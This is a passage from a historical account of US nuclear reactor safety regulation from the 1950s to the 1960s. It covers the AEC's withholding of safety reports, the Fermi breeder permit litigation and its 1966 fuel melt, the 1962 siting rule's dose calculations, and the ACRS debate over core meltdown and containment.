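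The AEC then hid the work itself. Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to report it. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". In October 1965 Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study.

Walker finds that withholding the update did not deprive engineers of any vital insight, since it mostly confirmed that a larger reactor could do more harm if all its safety systems failed. He also thinks officials had good reason to fear that opponents would use the figures to alarm people. But he calls the decision to withhold it "inept as well as ill-advised", because many people in the industry and some of its critics already knew about the study. The AEC had shown drafts of the study to the companies it regulated and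 had misled a member of the public who asked for them.

The refusal also kept attention on the subject. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the update in 1970, the AEC turned him down but promised a new study, which led to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

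## The Fermi reactor permit and unresolved safety questions, 1956 to 1966

In 1956, nine years before it withheld the Brookhaven update, the AEC tried to keep another safety document from Congress. Its own advisers, the ACRS, had written that they could not yet give assurance that the Fermi reactor, planned near Detroit, would be safe. The AEC held back their letter and let the reactor's owners start building. The reactor became the subject of the AEC's first contested licensing case, which reached the Supreme Court in 1961, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

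The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied for its permit in January 1956. It wanted to build a plant producing 100,000 kilowatts of electricity at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie. About 1,800 people lived within five miles of the site and two million within thirty, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960). The company's exclusion area extended at least 2,900 feet from the reactor on the land side. If the plant turned a third of its heat into electricity, the formula Teller's committee had used at Hanford would have required an empty radius of about 5.5 miles.

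### How a fast breeder works

Most reactors contain a moderator, such as water or graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. A fast reactor has no moderator, so its neutrons travel at thousands of miles per second. Some escape the core into a surrounding blanket of uranium-238, a common form of uranium that makes poor fuel. When a uranium-238 atom absorbs a neutron, it eventually becomes plutonium, which can fuel a reactor. At the Michigan plant, this breeding would produce about 1.2 times as much fuel as the reactor used, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961).

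Water would slow the neutrons, so the designers chose liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium carries heat well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water. The designers put a second loop of sodium between the radioactive sodium and the steam generators so that a leak in the generators would not involve radioactive material.

Melting fuel was especially dangerous in a fast reactor. In an ordinary water-cooled power reactor, the water is also the moderator, so the chain reaction dies away if the water is lost. A fast reactor runs without a moderator, so if its fuel melted and collected in a compact mass, the chain reaction could restart violently.

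Engineers also worried about the temperature coefficient, which describes how a reactor's reactivity changes as it warms up. Heating slows the chain reaction if the coefficient is negative, but speeds it up if the coefficient is positive, which produces more heat. Tests at EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho with less than a fiftieth of the Michigan plant's planned output, had shown a positive coefficient under some conditions.

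On November 29, 1955, scientists from Argonne National Laboratory investigated this by raising EBR-I's power while sharply reducing the flow of coolant. They knew the core might melt and had planned a fast shutdown. Mazuzan and Walker report that the operator misunderstood a signal and began inserting the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist noticed and triggered the fast shutdown, but part of the core melted. The episode took about two seconds. Analysts later concluded that the fuel rods had bowed as they heated, which increased reactivity.

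### The letter of June 6, 1956

The ACRS had told the company in 1955 to confirm its safety assumptions by experiment before running a reactor so close to a populated area. By March 1956 the company's physicist Wayne Jens had outlined three possible accidents but had calculated the energy of only one, equivalent to five tons of TNT. The containment building described in the Supreme Court's opinion could hold an explosion of 1,000 pounds of TNT. Jens's figure covered all the energy released and not only the blast, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much the safety review depended on which accident the reviewers considered credible.

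In its letter of June 6, the committee said it knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. Nobody knew what had caused EBR-I's instability, so the committee could not rule out the same fault in the Michigan design. It asked for tests of a redesigned EBR-I core and for oscillator experiments, in which operators vary the reactivity slightly and measure how the power responds. It was also not convinced that the containment would survive if molten fuel came together and restarted the chain reaction, and it wanted experiments with models of a collapsing core.

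The committee also wanted experience with a similar reactor. The closest one planned, a larger breeder in Idaho called EBR-II, was not due to start until 1959, about when the company hoped to open its own plant. The committee urged the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II and to turn it into a true prototype if the other research failed to settle the containment question. The committee could not say whether even a larger research program would provide the answers in time.

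The committee's members disagreed about the odds. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led its review of the reactor, estimated his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues at as low as 50 percent. He was optimistic about the questions the committee had listed but less so about problems nobody had thought of. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, many of them in "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. He thought the main purpose of a prototype was to reduce the chance of such surprises.

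Brooks also thought the committee should judge the hazard as conservatively as possible and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the country should accept. This was a sensible division of labor, but outsiders could not judge the commissioners' decision without seeing the committee's advice.

### How the AEC handled the letter

On June 28, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he would attend the plant's groundbreaking on August 8, although the commissioners had not yet voted on the permit. The next day, commissioner Thomas Murray read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for more research money. He also told Senator Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, about the letter. When Anderson requested a copy, the AEC sent him one but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", and he returned it. The AEC also refused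 to give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

AEC officials wanted to keep the letter secret because they feared that publication would make advisers less independent. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, also thought that readers would misunderstand a letter taken out of a continuing discussion. But Price had already given the company a copy in mid-June. When the commissioners learned this in October, they released the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

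Price's staff recommended the permit. The company had amended its application in July, promising many of the experiments the committee wanted. The staff agreed that important information was missing but expected to have it before the plant was ready. They doubted that research could ever rule out a meltdown, but concluded that the containment would hold the maximum credible accident. Price told the commissioners that everyone agreed about what the safety problems were and differed only in their "optimism or pessimism" about solving them.

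The commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray opposed, and the AEC issued it on August 4. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the agency would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety. "It may be some time before reasonable assurance can be obtained", he said, but waiting might delay an important program. McCullough, the ACRS chairman, told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, as long as the experiments went ahead.

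At Vance's urging, the AEC called the permit "conditional". As with other permits, the company could not run the reactor until its final hazards report showed "reasonable assurance" of safety. The condition, as the Supreme Court later quoted it, did not specify any experiment or the result required. The AEC could therefore decide later what evidence was sufficient, when the company would have much more money at stake.

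### The reforms of 1957

Anderson had his staff reconsider whether Congress should split the AEC. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because qualified people were still scarce. Anderson instead proposed the reforms that gave the ACRS its legal standing, made its reports public and required hearings. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC opposed all three. Anderson attached them to the Price-Anderson insurance bill, which the AEC badly wanted, and Congress passed the combined bill in August 1957.

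The AEC could still overrule its advisers, but it could no longer hide their doubts. The reforms did not remove the AEC's conflict of interest. During the public hearing on the Michigan permit, the agency signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The Joint Committee refused to authorize the first $1.5 million and assigned that amount to breeder research in the AEC's own laboratories.

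### The unions' challenge

Three labor unions, including the United Automobile Workers, had asked for the hearing in August 1956. They had many members near the site, but they also favored public power over private utilities, and Democrats in Congress encouraged them to intervene. The hearing ran from January to August 1957. Price had warned AEC consultants that testifying voluntarily might violate conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC later narrowed the warning, but Mazuzan and Walker found that no nuclear expert testified voluntarily for the unions.

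The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, instead questioned four ACRS members, who all stood by the 1956 letter but noted that research had advanced. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the project, testified that oscillator tests at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat could reveal an instability that would appear at 300. Manson Benedict, a committee member, accepted the principle but did not want anyone to try the tests in Michigan until he knew what had gone wrong at EBR-I.

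The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, while construction continued. It found reasonable assurance of safety "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", but conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of a significant radioactive release.

### Two courts and the money already spent

The unions appealed, and in June 1960 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the permit was illegal. Judge Henry Edgerton wrote that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The company expected to spend about $44 million, and he warned that once it had spent the money, the pressure to let the plant run "will be great and may be irresistible".

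Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, replied that an unfinished reactor could not expose anyone to radiation and that research on a new technology had to proceed step by step. He thought the company's wealthy backers could afford to lose their money, and he refused to believe that commissioners under oath would approve a dangerous plant to save that investment. But he conceded that in an ordinary commercial field, such as broadcasting, a large investment might subtly influence a licensing decision. The AEC was arguably more open to that influence than a broadcasting regulator, because it had promoted the project itself.

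On June 12, 1961, the Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan held that the AEC could wait until the operating-license stage to make its definitive safety finding. To permit construction, it needed only enough information to be reasonably assured that a reactor of that general type could run safely at the site. Brennan relied partly on the wording of the AEC's rules and on the Joint Committee's failure to object to the practice. The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. It stressed that the company was building at its own risk, that the AEC could not consider the investment when it ruled on operation, and that the plant could reach full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each.

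Justice William Douglas answered in dissent that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added that no agency wanted to be responsible for an expensive, useless plant.

The case for conditional approval was strongest where research needed the finished plant. The ACRS wanted some measurements from the completed reactor as its power slowly increased. The AEC also expected the company to save several years by building and doing research at the same time. But the commissioners still had their own interest in seeing the project succeed, even though they were barred from considering the investment. According to Time's *Nuclear Energy*, the plant cost $85 million, nearly twice the estimate presented to the appeals court. The reactor began operating in 1963, but its license does not show whether the evidence satisfied the commissioners or the investment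 swayed them, because they would have granted it in either case.

### The fuel melt of October 1966

In 1966, operators noticed unusual temperatures in the core and rearranged some of the fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods. On October 5 they raised the power again. Radiation alarms went off, and the operators shut the reactor down. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* puts the power at 50 percent, the highest the plant had yet reached, while Touran (2022) puts it at about 30 percent.

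In 1959, the builders had added zirconium beneath the core as protection in case the core melted. A piece of it had come loose and blocked about 97 percent of the sodium flow to two assemblies. Nearly 40 percent of one assembly and about 25 percent of the other melted.

No radioactivity escaped to the environment and nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016), and the melted fuel came nowhere near forming a new critical mass. The accident therefore did not test whether the containment could hold the explosion that had worried the ACRS in 1956.

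It was, however, the kind of surprise Brooks had predicted. The part did not exist in 1956, so even the strict finding the unions wanted before construction could not have covered it. The accident is better evidence for building a prototype at a remote site, where a similar fault might have appeared without a city nearby. It also supports raising the power in stages, since the blocked fuel would have produced more heat at full power. But experience elsewhere helped only if the owners used it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* notes that another sodium-cooled reactor, in California, had suffered a very similar partial meltdown seven years earlier.

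The owners removed the remaining zirconium pieces and installed equipment to detect such faults sooner. The reactor stood idle for nearly four years, then restarted and ran until 1972, when its owners closed it permanently, according to Michigan News Source.

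## The 1962 siting rule and its dose calculation

While the unions' case against the Fermi permit was in the courts, the AEC was writing a rule on how far reactors should be from people. Its first proposal, in May 1959, met so much opposition that the AEC started again. It published a second draft in February 1961 and issued the final rule in April 1962. Engineers call it Part 100, after its place in the federal code, 10 CFR Part 100.

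Eighteen months earlier, the ACRS had called numerical limits on reactor sites premature. A technical document known as TID-14844, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, was issued with the rule. In it, DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) wrote that the technology had not progressed far enough to quantify every significant safety factor, or to predict "with surety" how likely a plant's safety equipment was to malfunction. They calculated distances anyway, by assuming a severe accident and working out the radiation dose a neighbor would receive.

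### Three distances

The AEC wrote the rule in consultation with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The rule required each applicant to assume an accident at least as harmful as any credible one, which generally meant assuming that much of the core melted, and then to calculate three distances.

The exclusion area is the land around the reactor where the owner can control who enters and leaves. It must be large enough that a person standing on its boundary for the first two hours after the release would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and no more than 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm. The thyroid has its own limit because it collects inhaled iodine.

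The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area. People may live there, but only as many as the authorities could probably evacuate or shelter in time. The same two doses apply at its outer boundary, but to a person who stays there while the whole radioactive cloud passes. The AEC set no maximum population for the zone, because the number of people who can leave in time depends on roads and advance planning.

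The population center distance is measured from the reactor to the nearest edge of a densely populated center of more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and one-third times the distance to the outer boundary of the low population zone, and the AEC might ask for a greater distance near a very large city.

For a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, DiNunno and colleagues calculated distances of 0.88, 13.3 and 17.7 miles. The formula that Teller's committee had used at Hanford would have kept everyone out of a circle with a radius of about 12 miles. The new rule kept people out of only the first 0.88 miles and relied on evacuation for roughly the rest of that circle, so the owner would have to control about 2.4 square miles instead of 470.

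At a site with several reactors, the applicant could calculate the distances for each reactor separately if an accident in one could not start an accident in another. If the reactors were connected, the applicant had to assume that all of them released their fission products at once, unless it could convince the AEC that a smaller release was justified.

### Doses for comparison

The AEC took the 25 rem figure from advice on radiation workers, who could disregard one accidental dose of that size in a lifetime when adding up their exposure. The thyroid figure had no such precedent. The AEC did not regard 25 rem as an acceptable dose for the public, but its 1961 draft had called both numbers "conservative values", and some readers took this to mean that such doses were harmless.

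New York State's health department objected in a letter printed in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961). It pointed out that British medical advisers had set a limit of 25 rads to the thyroid after an accident, about a twelfth of the American figure, and that children's thyroids seemed especially prone to cancer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory thought it could justify a thyroid dose of at most 150 rem.

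The AEC kept 300 rem but dropped the word "conservative". In the final rule it called the two doses "reference values" for judging sites, and denied that they were acceptable limits for the public in an emergency. DiNunno and colleagues added that the values made sense only for reactors whose design already made a major accident exceedingly unlikely. The doses were also meant to be used with the pessimistic assumptions behind them. An applicant who aimed for 300 rem using realistic assumptions would have met a much weaker standard.

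### From a broken pipe to a dose

The sample calculation begins with a pressurized-water reactor that has run long enough to build up its full stock of iodine. A major pipe breaks completely. The coolant flashes into steam and escapes, the emergency water fails to keep the fuel cool, and the fuel melts. All the noble gases (such as xenon and krypton), 50 percent of the halogens (chiefly iodine) and 1 percent of the solid fission products reach the air in the containment building. Together, these materials carry about 15 percent of the core's radioactivity.

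Half of the released iodine then sticks to surfaces inside the building, and the other half stays in the air. The building leaks 0.1 percent of its air each day. The most important form of iodine, iodine-131, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so an average atom lasts a little under twelve days. About 1.15 percent of the airborne iodine-131 therefore leaks out before it decays.

Outdoors, the weather is bad for the neighbors. The wind blows at only one meter per second, always in the same direction, during a temperature inversion, when stable air spreads the cloud slowly. A person directly downwind breathes in

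A = (R × Q) / (π × u × σ_y × σ_z)

curies of iodine, where a curie is a unit of radioactivity. R is the breathing rate in cubic meters per second, Q is the number of curies that leak out, and u is the wind speed. The two σ terms measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upward. With the document's weather values, their product is 0.014 × d^1.5, where d is the distance in meters.

For the 1,500-megawatt reactor and a person at the edge of the low population zone, the iodine-131 works out as follows.

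| Stage | Assumption | Iodine-131, in curies |
|---|---|---|
| In the core | 25,100 curies per megawatt | 37.7 million |
| Released into the building | 50 percent | 18.8 million |
| Still in the air | Half of that | 9.4 million |
| Leaked outdoors before decaying | 0.1 percent of the air a day | 108,000 |
| Inhaled 13.3 miles downwind | 20 cubic meters of air a day | 0.00018 |

Each curie inhaled gives the thyroid about 1.48 million rem, so this person receives about 270 rem. Four other iodine isotopes add roughly 25 rem, for a total just under the 300-rem limit. The calculation for the exclusion area is the same, except that exposure lasts two hours and the person is assumed to be active and therefore breathing faster. Only about 780 curies of iodine-131 escape in two hours, but at 0.88 miles the cloud is so much denser that the dose is again about 300 rem.

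Because the cloud thins with the 1.5 power of distance, the required distance grows with the two-thirds power of the amount of iodine that escapes. Halving the release shortens the distance by only 37 percent, and cutting it tenfold shortens the distance by a factor of 4.6.

### How large the margins were

DiNunno and colleagues estimated how far most of their assumptions exaggerated the danger.

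| Assumption | Estimated effect of more realistic conditions |
|---|---|
| The stated fractions of the fission products escape from the core | No estimate; the degree of conservatism is unknown |
| Half of the iodine in the building stays in the air | Natural removal could cut the dose 3 to 10 times, instead of the 2 assumed |
| Sprays and filters remove no iodine | A further reduction of 10 to 1,000 times |
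| The building leaks at a constant rate | Dose 5 to 10 times lower, as steam condenses and the pressure falls |
| The wind never shifts | Dose 2 to 50 times lower if the leak lasts for days, and perhaps 3 times lower because the wind meanders |
| An inversion lasts throughout | Dispersion 5 to 1,000 times better in the weather of about 75 percent of the time |
| Nothing settles out of the cloud | Low population zone distance 2 to 5 times shorter |
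| The building and terrain block no gamma rays | Direct dose 2 to 1,000 times lower in some cases |

These factors show that the margin was large, but its size is uncertain. If the leakage, wind and weather factors were independent, multiplying them would lower the dose by a factor of 50 to 500,000. The calculation was an upper estimate for one kind of accident, and nobody could have used it to predict the effects of a real accident.

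Some of the uncertainties could have made the real dose higher than the calculated one. The total release into the building could in theory be six times as large as assumed, and the release of long-lived fission products 99 times as large. At some sites the weather would occasionally be worse than assumed. A newer method of calculating how the cloud spread gave the same results out to about seven miles, but somewhat higher concentrations beyond that. For a large reactor, the low population zone extended well past seven miles.

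The containment building was by far the largest of these uncertainties. The calculation allowed the pipe, the emergency cooling and the fuel all to fail, but it assumed that the building would stay intact and leak no faster than 0.1 percent a day. If the building failed completely at the start, DiNunno and colleagues wrote, the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" greater. By their figures, about 87 times as much iodine-131 would escape over the whole accident. If all the airborne iodine-131 escaped in the first two hours, the amount would be about 12,000 times what the calculation allowed for that period. A melting core might also break the containment itself, so the building's condition was not independent of the accident. The AEC took up this danger seriously only later in the decade.

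The population center distance was a partial answer to this problem. In the 1961 draft, the AEC had stated the aim that even in an accident "not normally considered credible", the number of people killed "should not be catastrophic". The AEC thus admitted that an accident could be worse than the worst credible one. But it did not calculate how many people would die if the containment failed, so the factor of one and one-third was not based on such a calculation. Theos Thompson, the ACRS chairman, told Congress that the committee accepted the population center distance as a "reasonable, though unprovable" statement of its judgment about the effects of radiation on large populations.

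### Fitting the rule to existing sites

The more practical reason the AEC chose these values was that they produced distances close to those it had already approved. DiNunno and colleagues tested the method on fifteen reactors that were proposed or approved for construction. The Dresden plant in Illinois needed an exclusion distance of 0.50 miles and had exactly that. The Fermi reactor needed to be 6.1 miles from a population center and was 7.5 miles away. Five of the fifteen fell short on at least one distance. Consolidated Edison's plant at Indian Point, north of New York City, had an exclusion distance of 0.30 miles instead of the required 0.48, and a Pacific Gas and Electric reactor in California was 3.0 miles from a population center instead of the required 4.6.

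This agreement showed that the rule was workable and broadly consistent with past decisions. But the AEC had chosen the method partly because it could reproduce those decisions, so the agreement was not evidence that they had been safe.

The calculation's assumptions left considerable room for adjustment. Oak Ridge told the AEC that its draft underestimated how much inhaled iodine reaches the thyroid. DiNunno and colleagues adopted the higher figure, which raised the dose from each curie of iodine-131 by about half. But for the low population zone, they also replaced the breathing rate of an active worker with a daily average, which was a third lower. The two changes nearly canceled, and the distance for a 1,500-megawatt reactor stayed at 13.3 miles. At the exclusion boundary, they kept the active worker's rate, and the distance grew from 0.70 to 0.88 miles.

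Both breathing rates were defensible. Oak Ridge wanted an even higher one, because people fleeing an accident would be frightened and breathing hard. Under the final document's method, that rate would have moved the edge of the low population zone from 13.3 miles to about 22, and the laboratory's thyroid limit of 150 rem would have moved it further, to about 35. A reader who saw only the 13.3-mile figure might have thought it far more certain than it was.

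### The fight over the sample distances

Almost everyone who wrote to the AEC about the 1961 draft wanted some guidance on sites. The argument was over Appendix A, which contained the sample calculation and a table of distances for reactors of different sizes. The AEC called the appendix an example, but companies expected the public and the regulators to treat it as law. A group at the University of Michigan Law School explained how this could happen without anyone intending it. Officials would hesitate to approve a site closer than the published distance, because they would have to defend the exception. Companies would foresee this and stop investing in safety equipment that might have justified a closer site.

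Foreign readers had the same fear. The Japan Atomic Power Company wrote that if Japan adopted the table, it would be practically impossible to find a site there for an American reactor. A German newsletter doubted that Europe had many suitable places 20 kilometers from the nearest town of 20,000 people.

General Electric told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that using one standard accident for every reactor would produce answers "dangerously lax for some applications and excessively restrictive in others". It wanted each applicant to analyze the worst credible accident for its own design. It also wanted to replace the population center distance with an index that added up the risk to every town within about 50 miles, weighted by the town's population and how often the wind blew toward it. This was sensible, since a small town downwind may be in more danger than a closer one upwind. But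 the index needed weather data and further development, while a utility looking for land could apply the AEC's rule with a map.

In the same letter, General Electric, one of the largest reactor manufacturers, argued that distance contributed little to safety. It cited the range of experts' guesses from Brookhaven's 1957 poll as an estimate of the chance of a serious accident, and doubted that a site could improve on this by more than a factor of ten or a hundred. General Electric also had a commercial reason to oppose isolation, because sending electricity a hundred miles cost a quarter to a third as much as the nuclear fuel.

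Thompson described the industry's position as "somewhat schizophrenic". Utilities wanted simple numbers so that they could buy options on land before speculators heard of their plans. Some of the same companies also wanted the numbers loose enough to let them build closer to cities. The ACRS favored flexibility and suggested deleting the example or adding several more.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) received 34 formal comments, according to its *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962). It moved the sample calculation out of the rule and into TID-14844, but kept the doses and the factor of one and one-third in the rule. The AEC also removed the sentence about catastrophic numbers of deaths, which Atomics International had said might alarm the public and Philip Sporn of American Electric Power had called unworkable. The final text refers instead to protecting people in large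 centers from "excessive exposure doses".

Moving the calculation to TID-14844 was a reasonable compromise. Applicants could still see how the AEC reasoned, and they could use different assumptions. But the rule referred them to the document as a "point of departure", so they had to justify any assumptions they changed.

The AEC largely left unanswered an objection from the American Public Power Association, which asked what would happen if developers built houses in a low population zone after the AEC had approved the reactor. The AEC would have to either let the reactor run and ignore its own requirement, or refuse and leave the utility's customers to bear the cost. Real estate firms had already announced an industrial district of more than 9,000 acres next to the Dresden plant. The AEC replied that it considered likely growth where it could, and that its guides tended to require enough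 isolation to prevent any immediate problem, but the rule gave it no power over the surrounding land.

### More isolation for less certainty

The AEC expected applicants to use the rule mainly for reactor types with an operating record. Its staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had worked out a stricter principle for novel designs in January 1961. If nobody had tested a design in a prototype or pilot plant, the AEC would apply the criteria more conservatively, and this "will result in more isolated sites". How isolated the site had to be would depend on how uncertain it was that the reactor would behave safely.

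Remote siting appeals to a regulator who cannot calculate the risk of a new reactor design. A company did not have to prove that its design was safe in every respect before building it. It could build far from people, gain experience there and use the results to argue for a closer site later. The company paid for the uncertainty through more expensive land and longer transmission lines, and the neighbors were less exposed to the risk.

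Sporn accepted that new reactors deserved more caution but thought the AEC was applying it at the wrong step. For an unproven design, he wrote, reviewers should assume worse accidents or larger releases, or lower the permitted dose, and then calculate the distance. Adding miles directly would produce "arbitrary rules" unrelated to the actual hazard. Bechtel, an engineering company, pointed out that some novel features might make a reactor safer.

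Sporn's approach works for dangers that reviewers can name. It helps less with those they have not thought of, which were the ones that had worried Harvey Brooks about the Fermi reactor. Extra distance gives some protection against an accident that nobody has analyzed, but the AEC never said how many miles to add for a given amount of uncertainty. The Fermi reactor passed the population test by 1.4 miles when DiNunno and colleagues treated it like a water-cooled plant. Nothing in the rule shows whether that margin was enough for a sodium-cooled fast breeder.

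In the final version, the AEC weakened the principle. It removed the sentence promising more isolated sites and allowed either distance or added equipment to make up for "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". A company could now put an unproven reactor closer to people if it installed more safeguards. Those safeguards might be unproven too, and the company would be relying on its engineers' understanding of a reactor that nobody yet understood well.

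### Equipment in place of distance

Engineered safeguards are systems that limit the harm once an accident has begun, such as the containment building, the sprays that wash iodine out of its air and the filters that trap it. Companies had wanted credit for them from the start, and the AEC's drafts had offered some. A 1960 draft, discussed in an ACRS letter signed by Leslie Silverman, treated the calculated distances only as "bench marks". The AEC could approve a closer site if the plant had "extensive and well proven engineering safeguards", and could reject a site that met the bench marks if the plant had unproven features. A year later, Thompson told Congress that the ACRS and the AEC were not yet completely willing to trade distance for engineering design.

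The dose calculation nevertheless gave companies a way to substitute safety equipment for distance. TID-14844 gave no credit for sprays and filters but estimated that they might cut the iodine dose by a factor of 10 to 1,000. If a company persuaded the AEC to accept a factor of 10, the population center distance for a 1,500-megawatt reactor would fall from 17.7 miles to 3.8, based on the iodine dose alone. With a factor of 100, it would fall to about 0.8 miles.

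Bechtel argued that design could reduce risk more than isolation could, and this was probably true for a plant whose safeguards worked. A spray that removes nine-tenths of the iodine protects everyone downwind, including the people just outside the fence. But a spray needs pumps, water and electricity during an accident that may have damaged all three, while distance protects people without any equipment. Whenever the AEC accepted equipment in place of distance, it also made the public more dependent on the containment building, because sprays and filters inside do little good if the building is open.

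Consolidated Edison had asked for greater emphasis on engineering in its comments on the draft rule. In December 1962, eight months after the AEC issued the rule, the company applied to build a reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. The reactor would be far larger than any that an American utility was then running. No adjustment of the distances could make the site acceptable, because the nearest population center was New York City and the plant would be inside it. The company offered an unusually strong containment building in place of distance. Walker gives a chapter to the debate over city reactors that followed.

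Residents, city politicians, and David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, opposed the plant. Lilienthal said publicly that he would not want to live in Queens if the company built it. The AEC's reviewers also had doubts about relying so heavily on safeguards that no accident had tested. Consolidated Edison withdrew the application in January 1964, explaining that it expected to buy hydroelectric power from Canada. The AEC therefore never had to decide whether equipment could replace distance entirely.

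The AEC let safety equipment replace part of the required distance. In 1966 it allowed Consolidated Edison to build a second reactor at Indian Point, with a thermal power of about 2,760 megawatts. DiNunno and colleagues had put the nearest population center at 17 miles from the site, which was ample for the first reactor. Without credit for sprays or filters, their method would have required almost 27 miles for the second.

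## Core meltdown and emergency cooling, 1966 to 1974

The dose calculation behind the 1962 siting rule assumed that a reactor's fuel melted but the containment building stayed intact. In the summer of 1966, the ACRS came to doubt that the containment of a large reactor would stay intact, because the melted fuel might breach it. The committee was then reviewing Consolidated Edison's Indian Point 2 and Commonwealth Edison's Dresden 3 in Illinois. It had expected little trouble with Dresden 3, a copy of a reactor already under construction at the same site.

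David Okrent, a physicist who chaired the ACRS that year, recalled that "a revolution in LWR [light-water reactor] safety occurred in 1966" (quoted in Wellock). Light-water reactors use ordinary water as their coolant. Okrent later wrote a long account of the committee's work, *On the History of the Evolution of Light Water Reactor Safety* (1978), and a shorter book on the same subject.

### How melted fuel could break the containment

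Indian Point 2 was to produce 2,758 megawatts of heat. It would still produce about 38 megawatts after an hour and 20 megawatts after a day, according to the 1955 formula for the heat a reactor produces after shutdown. The 250-megawatt plant in the 1955 paper would produce only 3.4 megawatts after an hour.

If a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, the fuel would melt and form a pool at the bottom of the steel pressure vessel. Its heat could escape only through the surface of the pool. A pool with eleven times the volume of another of the same shape has only about five times the surface area. If both give off the same heat per cubic foot, each square foot of the larger pool's surface must carry more than twice as much heat.

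Westinghouse, which designed Indian Point 2, gave the ACRS a timetable for an unchecked meltdown, recorded in *Minutes of Indian Point 2 Subcommittee Meeting* (Gaske, 1966). The water would rush out within 12 seconds. The first fuel would melt after 145 seconds, and the melt would go through the vessel after 2,300 seconds, or about 38 minutes. The company hoped that water around the outside of the vessel would cool the steel enough to keep the melt inside, but it had no experimental evidence that this would work.

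Once through the vessel, the fuel could melt through the concrete floor and into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", after the joke that the fuel was heading for China. The molten fuel could also fall into water and cause a steam explosion. The zirconium cladding around the fuel could also react with steam when hot and give off hydrogen, which can burn or explode. Walker adds that manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion to their reactors, which left the buildings less able to withstand the extra heat and pressure.

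Reviewers had until then counted the emergency cooling and the containment as separate layers of protection. According to Jordan (1983), in *Book Reviews*, Okrent found minutes from November 1965 in which the committee treated a core melt and a containment failure as independent events. But if a melted core always breached the containment, the containment would give no protection against a meltdown. Similarly, Hanford's backup balls would give almost no protection if a bent channel had already stopped the rods.

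The AEC's staff had not adjusted its analysis to account for this. At the June meeting Roger Boyd, one of the reviewers, acknowledged that the staff's position was inconsistent. The staff assumed a melted core when it calculated how much radioactive material and hydrogen would escape, but not when it considered what a mass of molten fuel would do to the building.

### Two permits and a withheld letter

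Neither manufacturer could show that its plant would survive a full meltdown. General Electric, which was to build Dresden 3, offered more ways to prevent one. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1966), the plant would have a high-pressure injection system, a flooding system, two core sprays and a connection to river water. The committee thought this combination would probably work, but warned of "interrelated modes of failure" and asked the company to make a pipe break less likely.

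Westinghouse offered two flooding systems and a "core catcher", a water-cooled steel tank beneath the reactor vessel that would have a heat-resistant lining. In its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966), the committee asked for more emergency water than the company had planned. It also wanted to see the final design of the emergency cooling before the company made "irrevocable commitments" to build it.

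The ACRS endorsed both plants on August 16, 1966, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued the Indian Point 2 permit on October 14. As with the Fermi reactor ten years earlier, the company could start building while important safety questions were still open.

Some members had agreed to the permits on the understanding that the committee would also send the AEC a strong letter about meltdowns. Okrent and two colleagues drafted it. They wanted better emergency cooling and reactors that could withstand a melted core even if that cooling failed. They also called for a research program that would reach "a high state of development" within two years. They considered existing designs adequate for remote sites but wanted more protection near cities.

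On September 8, the commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. They feared the public would misunderstand it, and Indian Point 2 already had opponents. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg proposed a task force instead. The committee agreed over the protests of some members. In October it sent a milder letter, *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), calling for prompt research on how molten fuel behaves and asking the industry to study designs that could withstand a failure of emergency cooling.

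### Stronger buildings or more pumps

The members who wanted stronger containment also wanted the safety systems to be diverse, meaning that they worked in different ways. General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so redundant that designers could assume it would prevent major core damage. The containment would then need to handle only milder accidents. Robert Richards, a company executive, dismissed what he called the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment.

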